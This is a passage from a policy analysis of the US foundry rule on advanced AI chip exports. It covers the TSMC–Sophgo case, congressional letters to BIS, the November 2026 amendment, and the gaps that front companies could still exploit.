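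The inquiry is probably still open. In August 2026 Moolenaar wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty", and neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a settlement since. In December 2025, however, the House Select Committee on China (2025) had praised the department for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly three million chips, as if the matter were settled.

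The outcome of the TSMC case will not test the foundry rule, because Sophgo placed its orders in 2023 and 2024 and TSMC stopped shipping to it before BIS published the rule. The case concerns whether TSMC broke the older controls, under which a 3A090.a chip for a Chinese company already needed a license. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in 2025 that TSMC should not have made a chip of this design for a company headquartered in China. If Heim is right, the shipments were already illegal, and the checks failed to stop them. The foundry rule leaves less to a foundry's judgment, but it still relies on the foundry to apply it.

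### Congress asks whether the rule is in force

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left the foundry rule's worldwide license requirement in doubt. In the summer of 2026, members of both parties pressed BIS to settle the question.

In a July 17 letter to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that the announcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the license requirement that made it effective, so that foundries could again supply unvetted intermediaries in third countries. Her evidence was mostly what BIS had left out of its guidance. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent need a license wherever they are located, but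 it did not address foundries that don't know who owns their customer.

Warren also pointed to frequently asked questions that BIS posted on June 17. The file name at first began with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule, but BIS later changed it to "May-31-FAQ". The file name alone is weak evidence, but Politico reported a few days later that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers, which makes it more likely that BIS had drafted an answer and decided against publishing it.

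Kessler testified at a House hearing on July 14 that a manufacturer that provides advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. That is correct on any reading of the regulations, but his statement does not settle whether a foundry needs a license when it has no idea that the customer is a front.

Moolenaar followed with a letter on August 6 asking BIS to confirm that the rule was still in effect. He described the industry more favorably than Warren had, writing that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that many companies seemed to treat the worldwide requirement as valid. He was concerned that some foundry might adopt the other reading, or use it as a defense if BIS brought a case. His evidence of harm was the Sophgo case, and he named no later diversion. He asked for a staff briefing by August 31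 on BIS's plans and on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring the rule.

The Commerce Department, TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo did not respond when Alper asked them about the letter for Reuters. Alper also reports that Republican senator Jim Banks had co-written a letter in June asking for tighter limits on what foundries make for Chinese companies' overseas units, and that Republican representative Bill Huizenga sharply criticized Kessler in July over similar concerns.

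Warren's legal argument is overstated, because the worldwide requirement was still in the regulations. In April BIS had extended a deadline under the foundry rule, which it is unlikely to have done if it considered the rule no longer in effect. Warren's argument about enforcement was stronger.

The November 2026 rule was the closest BIS came to publicly answering Moolenaar, who had suggested that it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries and packagers. BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but replaced the worldwide requirement with a list of destinations. Moolenaar still welcomed the result as "an important step" in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), which does not mention foundries.

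### The Sophgo order under the rule

One test of the rule is whether it would have stopped the order that prompted it. Sophgo has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and that listing would stop the order today, so the test assumes a similar company that BIS has not yet listed. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures about 665 square millimeters, according to published estimates, and TSMC made its version on a 7 nanometer process. Moolenaar's letter describes the shipments as unpackaged dies.

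Under the January 2025 text, the order would go as follows.

1. **Node.** A 7 nanometer logic die is an advanced-node logic chip, so the foundry must presume that it falls under 3A090.a.
2. **Designer.** The company is not on the approved list, and its Chinese headquarters rules out authorized status. Its datasheet cannot overcome the presumption, whatever performance it claims.
3. **Packaging by the foundry.** The customer wants bare dies, so the foundry cannot vouch for the finished package.
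4. **Approved packager.** If the customer names an unlisted packager, or none, nobody can give an acceptable attestation. If it names ASE, for example, ASE has to count. At 91 million transistors per square millimeter, the die has about 60 billion, twice the limit.
5. **License.** The presumption stands and the customer is Chinese, so the foundry must apply for a license that BIS presumes it will deny.

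The order therefore fails at the fourth step. This result holds for any die larger than about 330 square millimeters, because above that size a die made on this process exceeds 30 billion transistors by the density method.

The layout method leaves some doubt about whether the Sophgo die would exceed the limit. Nvidia's A100, another 7 nanometer chip, has about 66 million transistors per square millimeter, which would give the Sophgo die 44 billion. But Google's TPU v4 has only about 37 million per square millimeter if its die is close to 600 square millimeters. At that density, the Sophgo die would have fewer than 25 billion transistors and fall under the limit. An approved packager could then truthfully attest to the count, and the foundry would have only ordinary due diligence and the customer's false datasheet to go on. Huawei's die probably has more transistors than that, but the limit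 might not have caught a die of the same size with fewer transistors.

Under the text in force since November 19, 2026, the same order stops at the second step because a designer located in China cannot use a transistor count. The packager and the counting method therefore don't matter.

### The same die, ordered through a front company

A company that wanted to repeat the scheme would presumably not order from China again. The table shows what a foundry in Taiwan would conclude if a front company with a hidden Chinese owner ordered the same die. In this scenario, an approved packager in Taiwan finishes the processors and counts about 60 billion transistors, and the processors go to the front company's home country.

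| Front company | January 2025 text, with the worldwide requirement enforced | Text since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In Singapore, no status | License required | License required for delivery to Singapore |
| In Germany, no status | License required | No license apparently required |
| In Germany, authorized, with a false datasheet | No license apparently required | No license apparently required |

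In the second row, the November amendment weakened the rule, because a presumed chip no longer needs a license for Germany. The law still requires a license in this case because the real parent is Chinese, but the foundry does not know that.

The German front company also has a reason not to seek authorized status, because the foundry would then have to complete the vetting form and report the sales to BIS. The company would need a license or some status only if its chips went through one of the listed destinations, such as a packager in Malaysia.

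TSMC may be stricter than the rule. The Straits Times reports that TSMC's guidance since November calls for closer checks on customers' major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. According to Moolenaar's letter, TSMC has also cut ties with other companies over concerns like those about Sophgo. One was reportedly PowerAIR, a small Singapore company. The closer checks would give TSMC a fair chance of finding the German company's owner, but they are TSMC's own policy, and another foundry could do less.

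### What the rule still takes on trust

The false datasheet in the last row of the table has been the gap since January 2025. BIS vets approved designers in advance, and companies such as Apple and Qualcomm would risk a great deal by lying about one chip, but a front company set up for a single scheme has no reputation to lose. A careful foundry might find a claimed TPP below 1,600 implausible for a die of 665 square millimeters, but the vetting form does not cover performance, so BIS would not see the mismatch unless the foundry pointed it out.

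Ownership records are the next weak point, and they matter more now that a foundry's treatment of an order depends heavily on the designer's ultimate parent. A company register lists the registered owner, who may be a nominee acting for someone else. In a 2025 letter, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, urged the Commerce Department to help Malaysia build a program for screening the real owners of new data center companies. His letter was about smuggled chips rather than chip design, but a foundry that checks a Malaysian customer faces the same problem. The November rule partly avoids this problem by treating every unapproved designer in Malaysia alike. For designers in Germany, Japan or Taiwan, the foundry can rely only on the registers and its own inquiries.

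BIS's use of the reports is harder to judge. BIS receives them from every foundry, so it could notice that one unknown designer had placed large orders with both TSMC and Samsung, which neither company could see alone. But BIS may not learn for four months about a sale made at the start of a reporting period. If TSMC shipped nearly three million dies for Sophgo at an even pace from January 2023 to October 2024, it would have shipped more than 500,000 of them in four months.

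The reports are also useful only if BIS reads them closely, and it has other work. BIS extended the deadline for authorized designers partly because it needed time to process applications, and the November rule will bring it license applications for phone chips that foundries could previously ship without a license. Moolenaar's letter supports BIS's plans to expand its enforcement staff. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), a CSIS analysis, describes a department that emphasizes enforcement while engaging less with industry. That combination is awkward for this rule because foundries need BIS to tell them, for example, whether dummy transistors count or who the designer is when a service company does the layout.

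### Have foundry-made dies reached restricted companies since January 2025?

No public case shows that a die shipped by a foundry after the rule took effect reached Huawei or another restricted company.

In the best-known later finding, TechInsights reported in October 2025 that key parts of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, as the House Select Committee on China (2025) noted in a letter that December. This does not settle whether the rule stops diversion, because Huawei could have built the 910C from dies that TSMC made before the rule. Each 910C uses two dies, so a stock of nearly three million dies would be enough for almost 1.5 million processors. A teardown would be stronger evidence of diversion under the rule if it found a die design that TSMC did not start making until 2025.

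Chinese companies continued to get advanced chips openly. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report in which a source said some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7 nanometer process until November 19, 2026, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. This could have been legal if the chips stayed below both the performance thresholds and the transistor limit. According to the same report, TSMC had been able to check the computing power of certain Chinese designs to show that they were outside the controls. A performance check by the foundry was never one of the three ways to overcome the presumption. If TSMC relied on such checks alone, it applied the rule more loosely than the text allows, but the report may have left out the transistor count.

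Warren's letter quotes Politico's warning that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing", which describes a possibility rather than a known shipment. Much of the other evidence of diversion, including the smuggling through Malaysia that concerned Cotton, involves finished chips from companies such as Nvidia. The foundry rule can do little to stop diversion of those chips because the presumption does not apply to distributors or server makers.

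### Is the rule too weak or too broad?

Moolenaar calls the rule's requirements for foundries "indispensable" to keeping the US lead over China in AI, because they make a false datasheet useless. The Sophgo test supports this argument for customers in China, but the argument is less convincing for a front company in a country where designers can be authorized.

Critics who consider the rule too weak have mostly focused on the license requirement behind it. Warren argues in her letter, which draws on posts by former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, that the presumption achieves nothing unless BIS enforces a requirement to get a license. The November rule answered this objection for China, Southeast Asia's main chip hubs and Brazil. The objection is now stronger for a front company in Germany or Japan, because BIS has formally removed the worldwide requirement.

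The complaint that the rule is too broad comes mainly from industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association, for example, requested exemptions in 2025. Morales makes a similar point about the November amendment's effect on consumer chips. These critics are right that most of the affected chips are harmless. But a rule that does not rely on an unvetted designer's description of a chip will inevitably catch harmless ones, and exempting chips based on their stated purpose would bring back the weakness that Sophgo exploited.

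The two complaints are compatible. Since November, a Chinese phone processor with a TPP of 400 needs a license, while a large AI die for an unvetted company in Germany may not. Restoring the worldwide requirement only for chips that exceed the transistor limit would close much of that gap. It would also bring back some of the burden on honest designers in allied countries, though most could avoid it by becoming authorized.

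### What the public cannot see

BIS has published almost no data about shipments under the rule, so none of these assessments is based on such data. Foundries with authorized customers should have filed seven rounds of quarterly reports by November 30, 2026. The reports would show how many designers use authorized status, how many chips they buy and which warning signs foundries have dismissed.

Warren asked BIS for all the reports and vetting forms since May 2025, the number of license applications and their outcomes, and any letters to foundries or packagers about whether they needed a license. US law keeps much of this information from the public, but it entitles the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee to see it on request. Warren set a deadline of August 7, and BIS does not appear to have answered publicly.

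Even complete reports would omit sales to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, because foundries do not have to report those sales. For these customers, BIS would have to rely on license applications and on what foundries chose to disclose about orders that needed no license.
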